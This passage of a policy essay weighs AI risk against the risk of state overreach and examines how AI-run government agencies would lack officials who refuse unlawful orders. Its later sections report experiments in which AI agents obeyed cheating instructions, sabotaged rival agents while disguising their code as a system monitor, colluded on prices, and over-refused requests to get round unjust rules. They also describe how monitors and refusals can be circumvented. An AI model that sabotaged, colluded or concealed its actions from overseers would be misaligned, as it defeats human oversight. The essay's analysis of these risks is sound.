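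Buterin calls his programme "d/acc", where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised and democratic, and "acc" for acceleration. He wants people to speed up technologies that protect them without a central authority, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. He thinks free government survives more easily where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland. Where attack is easy, someone can offer to protect everybody and then stay in charge permanently.

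*d/acc* (2025), his follow-up essay, describes a hypothetical outbreak of a dangerous new virus in 2042. Most buildings filter their air, and pocket testers beep when the virus is present. About 60% of people wear masks when they hear the beep and stay home if infected, and the pandemic dies out.

This could work because an epidemic shrinks once each infected person infects, on average, fewer than one other. Suppose each would normally infect three, and air filtering halves that to 1.5. If 60% of people take precautions that cut the number they infect by 60%, the average falls to 0.96. Nobody has to coerce the other 40%, whereas the authorities in the earlier illustration had to stop 99.9% of attacks. But if each person would normally infect ten others, the same defences would only reduce the average to 3.2, and the epidemic would keep growing.

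Even imperfect defences weaken the case for mass surveillance, because surveillance should be judged only on the risk it removes beyond what they already prevent. The system in the earlier example cut the risk of catastrophe by 9 percentage points and added 3 points to the risk of permanent tyranny, so it would do more harm than good only if tyranny were more than three times as bad as the catastrophe. If better defences had already prevented two-thirds of catastrophes, the system would remove only 3 points of risk, and tyranny would need to be only slightly worse than the catastrophe for the system to do more harm than good.

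Buterin would accept restrictions if defences weren't ready in time. The criticism he found most compelling was that superintelligence might be only a few years away, too soon for d/acc to work. He first proposes making people legally liable for the harm their AI does. Users may be unable to pay, the problem Shavell identified, so Buterin would also hold the companies that build and host AI liable, and perhaps the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. Even then, nobody could pay for the damage from the worst catastrophes.

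If liability weren't enough, Buterin would put a lock on industrial AI chips that requires weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties. Withholding the signatures could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. The lock would apply to all the chips or none, so a government couldn't exempt its army. This would be an extraordinary intervention by Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, since it would stop many harmless users, though it wouldn't affect ordinary laptops. Buterin considers both measures temporary, because he expects whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

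### Safety at any price

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, thinks the risks of AI are real. In *All Watched Over* (2026), he objects to seeking perfect safety, which he says would fail and would take away people's liberty. He points out that there were real Soviet spies in the McCarthy period and real terrorists when Edward Snowden worked at the National Security Agency, but he thinks neither threat justified the loss of freedom.

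The last steps towards perfect safety reduce the risk least. In the earlier example, there would be an average of one successful attack per century without intervention, which means a 63% chance of at least one. Stopping 90% of attempts lowers that chance by 54 percentage points. Going from 90% to 99% lowers it by another 8.5 points, and going from 99% to 99.9% by only 0.9, while the monitoring probably becomes more intrusive each time. Barak's argument is strong if people could recover from the attack. If the attack would kill everyone, lowering the chance by 0.9 points would save about 75 million lives on average, and many people would give up a lot of privacy for that.

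Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, gives fear a larger role. In *Apocalypse Now*, an October 2024 Hoover Institution interview, he discusses two early 20th-century works of fiction in which the Antichrist, the great deceiver of Christian prophecy, takes over the world. Neither explains how. Thiel suggests that since 1945, when people began to fear weapons that could end civilisation, a ruler could gain power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising "peace and safety", a phrase from the New Testament. He applies this to Bostrom's argument, saying that stopping everyone from programming dangerous AI would require monitoring every keystroke, and that a world state would be like East Germany with nowhere to escape to.

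The argument doesn't require belief in prophecy. Ambitious people have a reason to exaggerate dangers they offer to manage. Thiel also thinks restricting technology would stop economic growth, and that people fighting over a fixed amount of wealth would end up with a more totalitarian government. *EA as Antichrist*, a summary of Thiel's views on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds the premise that AI is the only promising way to avoid this stagnation.

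Thiel takes catastrophe seriously. *The Pope and the Antichrist*, his First Things essay with Sam Wolfe, lists AI and nuclear weapons among today's existential dangers. He says people should worry about both Armageddon and a world state, but much more about a world state, because nobody else does. Saying nobody else does is an exaggeration, since Bostrom himself warned that a world government could be a single point of failure. The history since 1945 also doesn't fit Thiel's theory very well. A 1946 film presented Americans with a choice between "one world or none", yet 80 years later there is no world government and civilisation has survived. Fear of nuclear weapons produced treaties and inspections between states that remained rivals.

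Critics also point to Thiel's business interests. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, he called Bostrom, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist". In *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Lichtenberg (2026) observes that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate his companies. He adds that nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular AI rule is sensible if those who propose such rules are serving the Antichrist.

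The columnist Ross Douthat has suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist could use Palantir's surveillance technology. According to Reason, Thiel thinks a 21st-century Antichrist would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science. But a government that banned research would still need software to find the researchers, and Palantir would be well placed to sell it. Thiel's interests are a good reason to check his claims about which danger people neglect, though they don't make his argument wrong.

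### What each version depends on

The argument can be stated as five premises that together support the conclusion that the response to AI threatens liberty more than AI does. The table gives one interpretation of which premises each author needs.

| Premise | Narayanan and Kapoor | Barak | Howard | Thiel | Buterin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's dangers are less exceptional than many people fear | Yes | No | No | No | No |
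| Fear makes people accept controls they would otherwise refuse | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Restricting AI for safety's sake concentrates power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Those powers are hard to take back | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Less centralised measures can make the world safe enough | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

Only Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on the danger being less exceptional than people think. The others could accept that AI is extremely dangerous and still oppose most plans to control it. Howard's argument becomes stronger as AI becomes more powerful, because it then matters more if people are shut out of it. So it is a mistake to dismiss the whole position as complacency about AI.

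These authors disagree most with Bostrom about the premise on less centralised measures, since he arrived at surveillance by ruling out the alternatives. He would accept that the powers might be hard to take back. If he is right that nothing else would work, people have to compare two terrible outcomes, and pointing out that one is tyranny doesn't settle which is worse.

### Could a small restriction prevent a large one?

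A limited restriction now might protect liberty by preventing a disaster that would make people demand much harsher restrictions. Bostrom made a similar argument for building a careful surveillance system before a crisis. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that delay is dangerous, but they would use the time to build defences. They warn that governments that neglect resilience may be forced into measures that are more burdensome and less effective.

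Whether restricting early is better depends on how likely the small restriction is to grow. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an AI disaster in the next decade, and that a disaster would lead to permanent emergency rule half the time. With no restriction, the chance of permanent emergency rule is 10%. A licensing law that halves the chance of disaster would lower this to 5%. But if no disaster happens, the law has some chance x of gradually expanding into something just as bad. The total risk is then 5% plus 90% of x, so the law is better for liberty only if x is below about 5.6%.

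If open-weight models catch up within months, the law might lower the chance of disaster only from 20% to 18%. Its risk of expanding into permanent emergency rule would then have to be below about 1.2%. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the deaths the disaster would cause, which are a further reason for the law. But they illustrate why Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop. A law that expires unless parliament renews it, and that excludes personal computers, would probably be less likely to expand in this way than a general power to ban dangerous software.

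### Concentration without regulation

Leaving AI unregulated might concentrate power too. Barak worries that power could concentrate by default, because more capable AI requires more chips, data and electricity, which few organisations can afford. Howard concedes that companies with the best models can use them to build better ones, and that Google's products bring in data that improves its models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google came to dominate the business market without a licensing law to protect them.

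Buterin doubts that competition will fix this by itself. Ethereum's supporters try to prevent any one program from dominating the network, and it took their efforts to cut the share relying on a program called Prysm from above 70% to under 45%. He also fears that a self-improving superintelligence could pull ahead of its rivals too quickly for anyone to restore the balance.

Some objections to regulation therefore apply even where there is no regulation. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an earlier post on Narayanan and Kapoor's website, warns that if most people use models from a few providers, those providers will have outsized power over what counts as acceptable speech. They would have that power with or without licences. Licensing could make matters worse by keeping new competitors out, but requiring the leading companies to accept outside audits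 might make secret loyalties easier to find.

It also matters whether a restriction applies to everyone equally. In all nine online polls that Buterin ran in 2023, most respondents said they would rather delay highly advanced AI by a decade than let one company, government or international body monopolise it, though his followers are not a random sample. A licence gives its holder a lead over everyone else, which a universal delay would not. But someone would still have to enforce the delay, and that enforcer would need oversight.

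### Who would build the defences?

The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI is changing employment slowly, but disagrees that its risks are normal. By their account, he argues that AI develops dangerous abilities even its makers don't anticipate, and that this justifies extraordinary rules against selling some products. They reply that he is vague about the rules, and that relying on them is brittle because one breakthrough that made models much cheaper to train could spread the dangerous abilities anyway. A society that had neglected its defences would then suffer more.

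This only partly answers Thompson. A government can't easily prepare for a danger that nobody has thought of, but delaying a system's release gives people time to discover the danger while few have access to the system. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders a head start, so the disagreement is mostly about how long a delay governments can enforce and what they would have to give up to enforce it.

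The problems in Buterin's historical examples also came with more warning than AI dangers might. He points to London's smog and the damaged ozone layer, where later technology and deliberate effort repaired harm from earlier technology. People had years to notice those problems and were still around to fix them. An engineered virus could spread worldwide in weeks, so defences would have to be in place beforehand.

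It isn't clear that anyone would pay for defensive technologies. A company that makes its own software safer bears the cost, while much of the benefit goes to strangers. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* objects that a culture of building such technology may not last if incentives work against it. Buterin partly anticipates this objection, and devotes much of his 2025 essay to ways of funding projects that benefit everyone but earn little money.

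Governments could pay for resilience, but Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have done too little. Legislatures would have to fund it, agencies would have to cooperate, and hospitals, schools and power companies would have to improve their security. By contrast, a president can restrict a handful of AI companies with one order. Resilience may therefore require more state capacity than a ban, which is awkward for a position that appeals especially to people who distrust the state. If the government can't organise resilience, the choice may be between intrusive restrictions and weak defences.

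### What would change their minds

Narayanan and Kapoor are the clearest about what evidence would count against their argument. They treat the speed of adoption as a key measure, because regulators might be too late if organisations rapidly gave AI control of consequential work. They would also reconsider restrictions in cybersecurity if AI began to favour attackers over defenders. Buterin would want a slower transition if AI close to superintelligence started doing things that risked catastrophic damage. Barak asks people to be empirical about the risks and the remedies, but doesn't say how much evidence would justify a restriction.

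Howard doesn't say what would prove him wrong, but his argument would be weaker if a licensing scheme let new developers in, or if open models led to attacks that the wider community couldn't contain. Thiel's theory is harder to refute, because he can read any call for international safety rules as a step towards the world state. Still, if countries agreed to strict limits on AI and those limits stayed narrow for decades, that would count against it.

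People who want restrictions should also say what would change their minds. Their case would be weaker if open models acquired abilities that experts had called too dangerous to release, and serious harm didn't increase over the following years. It would also be weaker if laws aimed at a few large developers kept expanding to cover ordinary users. Thompson's view would be less persuasive if new abilities kept surprising developers but ordinary security measures dealt with them.

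Open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so researchers can often check predictions about common harms, such as fraud or hacking, fairly quickly. Predictions about rare catastrophes are much harder to check. If the chance of one were 10% a year, there would still be a 35% chance of a decade without one. At 1% a year, that chance would be 90%, and after such a decade, people who thought the danger imaginary would seem to have been right.

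## How organisations run by AI would differ from liberal democratic institutions

The people who enforce a licensing law or run a surveillance system help determine whether it stays within its limits. Officials who object to an order can ask for it in writing, work slowly or contact a journalist. An AI-native organisation, in which AI agents do most of the work and humans set goals or supervise, would have far fewer people who could do this.

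No ministry is run by AI yet. Bullock and colleagues examined the US government's inventory of over 1,000 AI uses and found mostly software that sorts data, makes predictions or advises officials. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, agree that AI has not yet transformed the executive branch, but they expect it to. The evidence therefore comes mainly from companies and experiments. For example, Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes offices where people set the strategy and the company's model Claude does the work.

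### One supervisor, a thousand workers

In September 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents, directed by one researcher, had written in 11 days. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second attempt with 1,000 agents and no researcher directing them. It took 28.7 hours and produced a proof a seventh as long as the first. One lead agent had to divide the work among 999 helpers, who claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database. Anthropic gave the agents a head start with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the first project.

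The AI team worked for up to 28,700 agent-hours, roughly 14 years of full-time work for one person, and its only manager was another AI. A human organisation with 1,000 workers would need 111 managers if each supervised ten people, and any of those managers might ask why the organisation was doing this work.

AI agents do much worse on work that a computer cannot check. A proof is unusually easy to delegate because a computer can check every step, but no program can check whether an official was right to deport someone. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that teams of up to 80 agents, asked to build a fantasy game, produced bad games whether or not one agent acted as chief executive. Governments may therefore start by automating the work whose results are easiest to count, such as debts recovered or people removed from the country, which are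 also numbers that a harsh government would want to raise.

### Who would refuse?

In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Several commanders refused orders, and Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests that their refusal probably prevented a greater catastrophe.

People have reasons to refuse illegal orders, and AI lacks these reasons by default. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that American officials have legal protection if they refuse to break the law, may face prosecution under a later president if they obey, and have their own moral convictions. Officials can also leak information, and the public learned of the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison because conscientious employees spoke up. Developers, however, will design government AI to keep secrets.

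Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) compared how often humans and AI models obey instructions to cheat in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. They paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so lying was profitable, and had some of them write instructions for a human or an AI to report for them. They ran a similar experiment on declaring income for tax. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat outright, although they lost money by refusing, while AI models carried out about 60% to 95%. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may behave differently.

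The same research suggests that a ruler may not need to give an illegal order. In the study, 95% of people were honest when they reported their own die rolls, but only about 15% chose full accuracy when they could set a dial for a machine reporting for them anywhere from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A minister could similarly tell an automated agency to maximise recovered debts and never ask how it did so.

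Newer models refuse some requests for help gaining power. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models and found that they refused 23.6% of requests for help taking power from someone else, rising to 41.3% when a whole society would lose power. The tests used single questions that mentioned no illegal methods, and the researchers had switched off the models' reasoning, so an agent with access to police files might behave quite differently. Average refusal rates for all requests to shift power also ranged from 1% to 35% depending on the model, so a government that is refused by one model can buy another that refuses less often.

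A good official accepts correction but won't follow every order. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) found that only two of twelve AI models did both. Seven were so compliant that they were as easy to exploit as they were to stop.

Copies of a model also tend to act alike. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started work together chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their version of the code. Suppose that an agency's 200 officials receive an unlawful order and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing. About ten will refuse, and although they couldn't stop the agency, they could alert a court or a newspaper. The chance that nobody refuses is only about 1 in 28,000. If 200 identical agents replace the officials and always make the same choice, that chance rises to 95%. The agents would be the better safeguard if developers could train a model that nearly always refused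 unlawful orders, because then the whole agency would stop at once.

Whoever gives the orders can also keep rewording one that an AI refuses. An official who has rejected four versions of an order will remember them and may tell someone, but a model that starts each conversation afresh has no record of the earlier versions and can't report them. If a model refused 41.3% of the time and each rewording were an independent attempt, it would refuse all five versions of an order only about 1% of the time.

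### Too fast to contest

Courts protect people best when they can stop an unlawful act before it happens. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that an automated agency might complete such an act before a judge could intervene. Victims would then have to seek compensation, which is hard to win from the federal government and of little use to someone already deported to a dangerous country.

The usual proposal is to keep a "human in the loop", but *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) argues that this is not enough for AI agents. Reviewing every decision would also take many people. If 1,000 agents each decide a case every five minutes, day and night, they decide 288,000 cases a day. A person who spends five minutes on each case can review 96 in an eight-hour working day, so reviewing them all would take 3,000 people.

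Thirty reviewers could check a random 1% of cases. If the system wrongly decided one case in a thousand, they would have a 94% chance of drawing at least one of those cases on the first day. But if someone used the system to harass 50 political opponents, the sample would have only a 40% chance of including any of their cases, and a single case might look normal by itself. Random checks are therefore much better at finding widespread mistakes than at finding targeted abuse.

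Automating one step doesn't always make the whole agency fast. Bullock and colleagues cite a tax department whose software identified fraudulent firms that inspectors then confirmed didn't exist. But the department had no clear process for acting on the findings and often followed up late. This inefficiency helps criminals, but for now it also limits what an abusive government can do with accurate software.

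### Decisions, agencies and elections

Bullock and colleagues examine government at three levels, which are individual decisions, the shape of agencies, and democratic input. For individual decisions, they cite research recommending that AI act alone only when a decision is clear, repeatable and fairly simple. If artificial general intelligence did nearly everything better and more cheaply than officials, they expect agencies would give it most decisions by default and officials would become supervisors. It would then be harder to hold anyone to account, because nobody can punish an AI as they would a person. One model shared by many agencies could also repeat the same mistake in all of them.

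Officials also use discretion to soften rules that would be harsh if applied every time. Governments can regulate only what they can measure, and AI could let them measure so much of society that "perfect enforcement" becomes possible, with a penalty for every minor offence.

Bullock and colleagues illustrate this with the 2022 recall of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. Human drivers often roll slowly through a stop sign when the junction is empty. This is illegal, but police usually ignore it. Tesla's cars did the same until the US road safety regulator's recall, when Tesla removed the behaviour from nearly 54,000 cars with a software update. Bullock and colleagues say the software had learned the habit from data on human driving, but Tesla had programmed it as a feature, which worked only at low speed when the car detected nobody nearby. This makes the example stronger, because a regulator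 can find a written setting once and have it changed in every car, which is impossible with the habits of 54,000 drivers.

Legislatures usually set penalties on the assumption that most offenders won't be caught. Suppose a driver rolls through one stop sign a day and the police catch one violation in 5,000, or about one every 14 years. A $200 fine is a mild deterrent. With perfect enforcement, the same driver would owe $73,000 a year, and the legislature would have to cut the fine to four cents to keep the average penalty per violation unchanged. Bullock and colleagues hope that automation will expose outdated laws and prompt reform. Reform seems plausible for stop signs, since nearly every voter drives, but it is less likely for offences that mostly poor or unpopular people commit.

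People could also use AI to create complicated financial arrangements or synthetic identities that make them less legible. Bullock and colleagues expect an arms race, in which the sheer number of AI agents acting for their users might make society less legible.

Automation moves discretion upwards within agencies. A caseworker who meets claimants can make exceptions, but once software decides, only the system's designers can. Bullock and colleagues describe two ways this might happen. A single AI system could copy itself for each task and do an agency's entire work, or separate AI agents could fill separate offices, as in the sociologist Max Weber's account of bureaucracy. Separate offices could at least check one another. Bullock and colleagues warn that without deliberate arrangements to spread control, very few people would make the decisions, which is incompatible with a free society.

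Separate offices would help less if their staff went along with one another. Anthropic gave groups of four AI agents a choice in which the facts they all knew pointed to the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent pointed to the right one. With most models, the groups chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent given all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups running the best model were right about 85% of the time. Human committees make the same mistake, so this is more a reason to doubt that AI committees would correct it than a reason to prefer human ones.

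Dividing power between branches of government may not be enough of a safeguard either. O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI to strengthen the president more than Congress, because a president can direct it alone, while members of Congress must first agree. AI could also act as the president's "cognitive proxy", applying the president's preferences to decisions at every level. This could be more democratic in one respect, since unelected officials sometimes obstruct policies that people voted for. But voters can judge only the actions they find out about, and obedient AI systems are less likely than human officials to disclose them.

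At the third level, democratic input, Bullock and colleagues raise a more speculative idea, a "digital twin" that learns a citizen's views and speaks or votes for them. They suggest that a twin that is right 99% of the time might be a reasonable proxy for someone without time to study an issue. Whether 99% is good enough depends on whether the errors are random or shared. Random errors nearly cancel out over millions of votes. But if the twins shared a bias that moved 1% of all votes from one candidate to the other, the margin would shift by two percentage points, more than the popular-vote margin in the 2024 US presidential election.

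### One tax audit, two agencies

A single case illustrates the effect on an individual. A cleaner who also organises tenants' protests claims the Earned Income Tax Credit, an American payment to low-paid workers, for the grandson who lives with her. A White House aide asks the tax agency to audit activists. The request is a crime under US law, and any agency employee who receives it must report it.

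| Step | Who can object in a human agency | Who can object in an automated agency |
|---|---|---|
| The aide makes the request | The official who receives it can refuse, and must report it | The AI, if its developer trained it to refuse |
| The agency selects returns to audit | An analyst may notice that the names are all activists | Nobody, if the AI compiles the list and no human reads it |
| A letter asks for proof that the boy lives with her | The cleaner, who has 30 days to reply | The cleaner, perhaps with help from her own AI |
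| The agency weighs her evidence | An examiner can accept an unusual document or question the audit | The AI can accept the document, within limits set by its designers |
| The agency rejects the claim | A supervisor can decline to sign | A supervisor, who may be approving thousands at once |
| She appeals | An appeals officer, then a judge | Possibly a copy of the same AI, then a judge |
| The audits continue | Staff can go to an inspector, Congress or the press | Outsiders, if they can read the system's records |

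Automation leaves the cleaner's own rights almost intact, and she may even win more easily. But she knows only about her own case, so she can prove that her grandson lives with her but not that everyone else on the list is an activist. Automation mostly removes the people who could see that pattern.

According to Bullock and colleagues, simple software already opens these audits, and it concentrates on this tax credit because fixed rules can easily process the returns. This helps explain why Black single mothers face so many audits.

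Australia's Robodebt scheme also suggests that human objections are less reliable than the middle column implies. From 2016, fairly crude software estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly pay by averaging their yearly income, then sent many of them letters claiming that they owed money. The number of letters rose from about 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method was unlawful, and from 2017 members of a tribunal ruled against it in individual cases. The government didn't appeal, which kept those rulings out of public view. Many officials could have objected and some did, but the scheme continued until 2019, by which time the government had claimed at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

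### Designs meant to restore restraint

*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that AI agents with powers such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment should refuse to break a core set of laws, whoever gives the order. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their superiors and have no such limit. Congress could make funding conditional on the government proving that its agents follow the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts.

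Developers would have to build respect for the law into AI agents because punishment may not work. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues that threats might not deter agents whose motives differ from ours, and that people might be unable to disable agents more capable than themselves. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* explains that the limit on agents should be law rather than morality because law has a small set of authoritative written sources and established ways to settle disputes about what it requires.

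Law-following AI is a safeguard only if it still follows the law when nobody is watching and no secret phrase can turn that behaviour off. Someone independent must also decide what the law means, since a president's own lawyers could declare an order legal. Even then, the AI protects people only as well as the law does, and a law-following border guard in East Germany would have stopped people from leaving.

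The evidence that training can produce this behaviour is mixed. When Köbis and colleagues reminded models that dishonesty violates principles of fairness, the three newer models mostly kept cheating at dice. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's request. In a ministry, the official writing the request would be the person the ban needs to restrain. *Blind Refusal* (2026) describes the opposite fault, which suggests that models can learn to respect rules without learning which ones deserve it. Models refused 75.4% of requests for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority or open to a justified exception, although in most cases they discussed what was wrong with the rule.

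Another safeguard is requiring several parties to approve the most dangerous actions. Forethought suggests this for autonomous weapons, along with a limit on how much force one person can command. Joint approval works only if the parties judge independently. If three independent approvers each miss one unlawful order in ten, all three will miss the same order only once in 1,000, whereas three copies of the same AI system that always agree will miss it once in ten.

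Copies of a model may also cooperate when they shouldn't. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and those without one still matched prices to the penny by watching public listings. The experiment tested pricing rather than decisions about arrests, but it is a good reason to have humans or very different models approve such decisions.

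Independent auditors could look for the patterns that the cleaner can't see, but they would need complete records and the right to read them. Forethought recommends that governments log their use of AI, and notes that companies often can't check what a government does with their models because contracts forbid them to keep the data. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* argues that every American body that can now test the strongest models belongs to the executive branch. Those bodies have good reason to check a model for hidden loyalty to its developer or a foreign power, but little reason to check for hidden loyalty to the executive.

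Martin's experiment shows that a large team of agents can be monitored closely, at least in a laboratory. A classifier checked every command and file edit by the 1,000 agents before it ran, and a second system reviewed their actions afterwards. But records can still be misleading if agents hide what they did. When Anthropic gave three agents incompatible instructions for the same piece of software, some sabotaged the others and disguised their code as a routine system monitor or another agent's work. A stronger model, Mythos 5, did much better, with 98% of its runs ending in a truce.

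Congress and the courts could also have AI systems that answer to them. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether developers could design the executive's AI to report abuses to Congress or comply with court orders automatically. The Institute for Law & AI points out that Congress can't foresee every design choice that matters, but would be unwise to rely on the executive's good faith. A legislature with its own experts and models could respond to problems as they arose. This assumes that its members want to check the president, and those in the president's party may not. The branches would also need different models, or at least separate audits, because a flaw in a shared model would affect all of them.

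So far, legislatures have mainly used AI for routine work. According to Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), 20% of state legislative staff in the United States reported using it, and another 40% were considering it. If legislators use AI mainly to turn party leaders' wishes into law, they will give away their own power. France has a model that helps its parliament consider amendments, but it came from the government, which parliament is supposed to hold to account.

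### The case for automated agencies

Human officials can be arbitrary. In 2007, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag reported that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same court granted it to 88%. Two copies of one model would almost certainly differ less. They might be equally wrong, but an appeal court could correct both together.

Auditors can also test an AI in ways that no official would tolerate. They can submit the same file twice, changing only the applicant's nationality, and repeat this thousands of times. Martorell and colleagues used a similar method to test how models respond to requests for help taking power, collecting 495,936 answers. They found that models were more likely to help others take power from the United States than to help Americans take power from others, a bias that would be very hard to notice in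 a few conversations. Forethought adds that AI agents create records automatically and often reason in writing, and that other AI systems can search this material for signs of abuse. The written reasoning may not accurately reflect how a model reached its decision, though officials' explanations can have the same flaw.

More capable AI might be fairer than the crude automation that agencies already use. Bullock and colleagues think it could take a taxpayer's circumstances into account instead of starting an audit over a small discrepancy, and could analyse rich people's complicated returns. The agency would still have to choose to audit the rich.

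Citizens would have AI too. Many people lose benefits because they don't understand a letter or miss a deadline, and a cheap AI adviser could help them avoid this. But if the share of people who contest a decision rose from 5% to 50%, tribunals would need ten times the capacity, or AI of their own. Advisers working for many claimants could also compare cases, with their clients' permission, and notice if an unusual number of the people losing benefits were activists. That would restore some of the protection that observant human analysts used to provide, provided the government couldn't control the advisers or read their files.

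## What past crises did to state power

People who fear the reaction to AI more than AI itself mostly expect emergency powers to outlast the emergency. Governments have taken such powers during wars and epidemics, after terrorist attacks, and in response to the atomic bomb. In most of these cases, enough time has passed to see which powers they gave back.

### The ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known account in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that government grows suddenly in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but not back to the path it was on before, which he called the "ratchet effect."

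A ratchet is measured against the earlier growth path because government may have been growing anyway. Suppose its size is 100 and grows by 2% a year, so that it would reach about 113 after six years. If a war pushes it to 300 and it falls back to 130 by then, the ratchet is the 17-point difference between 130 and 113. The gap also has to last to count as a ratchet. If growth then slowed to 1% a year, the old path would catch up in about 15 years, and the war would have had no permanent effect.

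Higgs cares more about what a government may do than about how much it spends. Hiring a million soldiers at market wages makes a government bigger, while conscripting them gives it a new power over people. He thinks democracies turn to commands in a crisis because commands hide costs. Suppose each recruit would want £40,000 a year to enlist. Hiring a million of them costs £40 billion a year, which voters will notice in their tax bills. Conscripting them at £10,000 each costs taxpayers only £10 billion, and the soldiers bear the other £30 billion.

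Some of these powers survive because new agencies acquire staff and clients who defend them. An entry on the economics website Econlib gives the example of New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War. But Higgs puts more weight on what people learn from living under emergency powers. Opponents of wartime planning warn that it will end freedom, but elections still take place on time and the churches stay open. People conclude that the warnings were exaggerated and object less the next time. If he is right, emergency powers may be more likely to become permanent when a government uses them mildly than when it abuses them.

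The British economists Peacock and Wiseman (1961) had noticed a similar pattern earlier. In *Government Expenditure by Economic and Functional Categories*, they argued that voters in quiet times want more from government than they will pay for, so the taxes they will tolerate limit spending. In a war, voters accept taxes they would otherwise have refused, and they go on accepting them afterwards, which is known as the "displacement effect". Before the First World War, some authorities thought it extreme to suggest that the state could reasonably take 10% of national income, but after the war, two or three times as much caused no general outcry.

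The world wars also led tax authorities to adopt new techniques. They learned to assess low earners during the First World War, and during the Second they began to deduct income tax from wages before workers received them.

Crises don't always expand the state permanently. Peacock and Wiseman found no observable permanent rise in the state's share of the economy after the Napoleonic Wars, partly, they argued, because Parliament wanted to spend as little as possible and saw wartime revenue as a temptation. According to the Office for Budget Responsibility's *300 years of UK public finance data*, Britain scrapped its unpopular wartime income tax in 1816. But the government still knew how to collect the tax, and in 1842 it brought it back as a temporary measure to replace revenue from tariffs. It later made the tax permanent.

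### How well the spending figures fit

British public spending looks at first like a clear case of the ratchet. The Institute of Economic Affairs (2017), a free-market think tank, gives these shares.

| Period | Government spending as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | Generally 10–15% |
| 1917 | 51.1% |
| 1920 | 22.9% |
| Much of the inter-war period | 27.5–33.7% |
| 1944 | 75.6% |
| 1955 | 36.5% |

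These figures use GDP at factor cost, which leaves out taxes on products, so the shares look larger. The Office for Budget Responsibility puts the Second World War peak at 62%. The pattern is much the same on either measure. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Total UK public spending* finds that spending in the 1950s was about ten percentage points of national income above its pre-war level.

The details fit less well. By 1920 spending had fallen to within about ten points of its pre-war range, then rose again in peacetime. Some of the remaining increase went toward paying for the war. Interest on the national debt took a quarter of government receipts between the wars, and these payments gave officials no new power over anyone. UK Parliament's *Where the money goes* mentions both this interest and a greater acceptance of high spending.

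The economist Tyler Cowen objects that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world. He adds that many Western governments were already growing before 1914. Bryan Caplan writes on Econlib (2014) that he had firmly believed Higgs's account for over a decade until he read this criticism.

Durevall and Henrekson (2010), in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-run Government Expenditure*, looked in Swedish data from 1800 and British data from 1830 for sharp rises in spending that later cuts did not reverse. They found one in both countries after the First World War, even though Sweden had been neutral. After the Second World War, they could find such a rise in Britain only by ignoring the underlying upward trend, and in Sweden the steady expansion of the 1950s and 1960s hid any sign of one. They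 also tested a version of the ratchet in which spending rises more in recessions than it falls in booms, and concluded that it wasn't a general cause of government growth. From 1920 onwards, income and the numbers of children and old people tracked spending much better.

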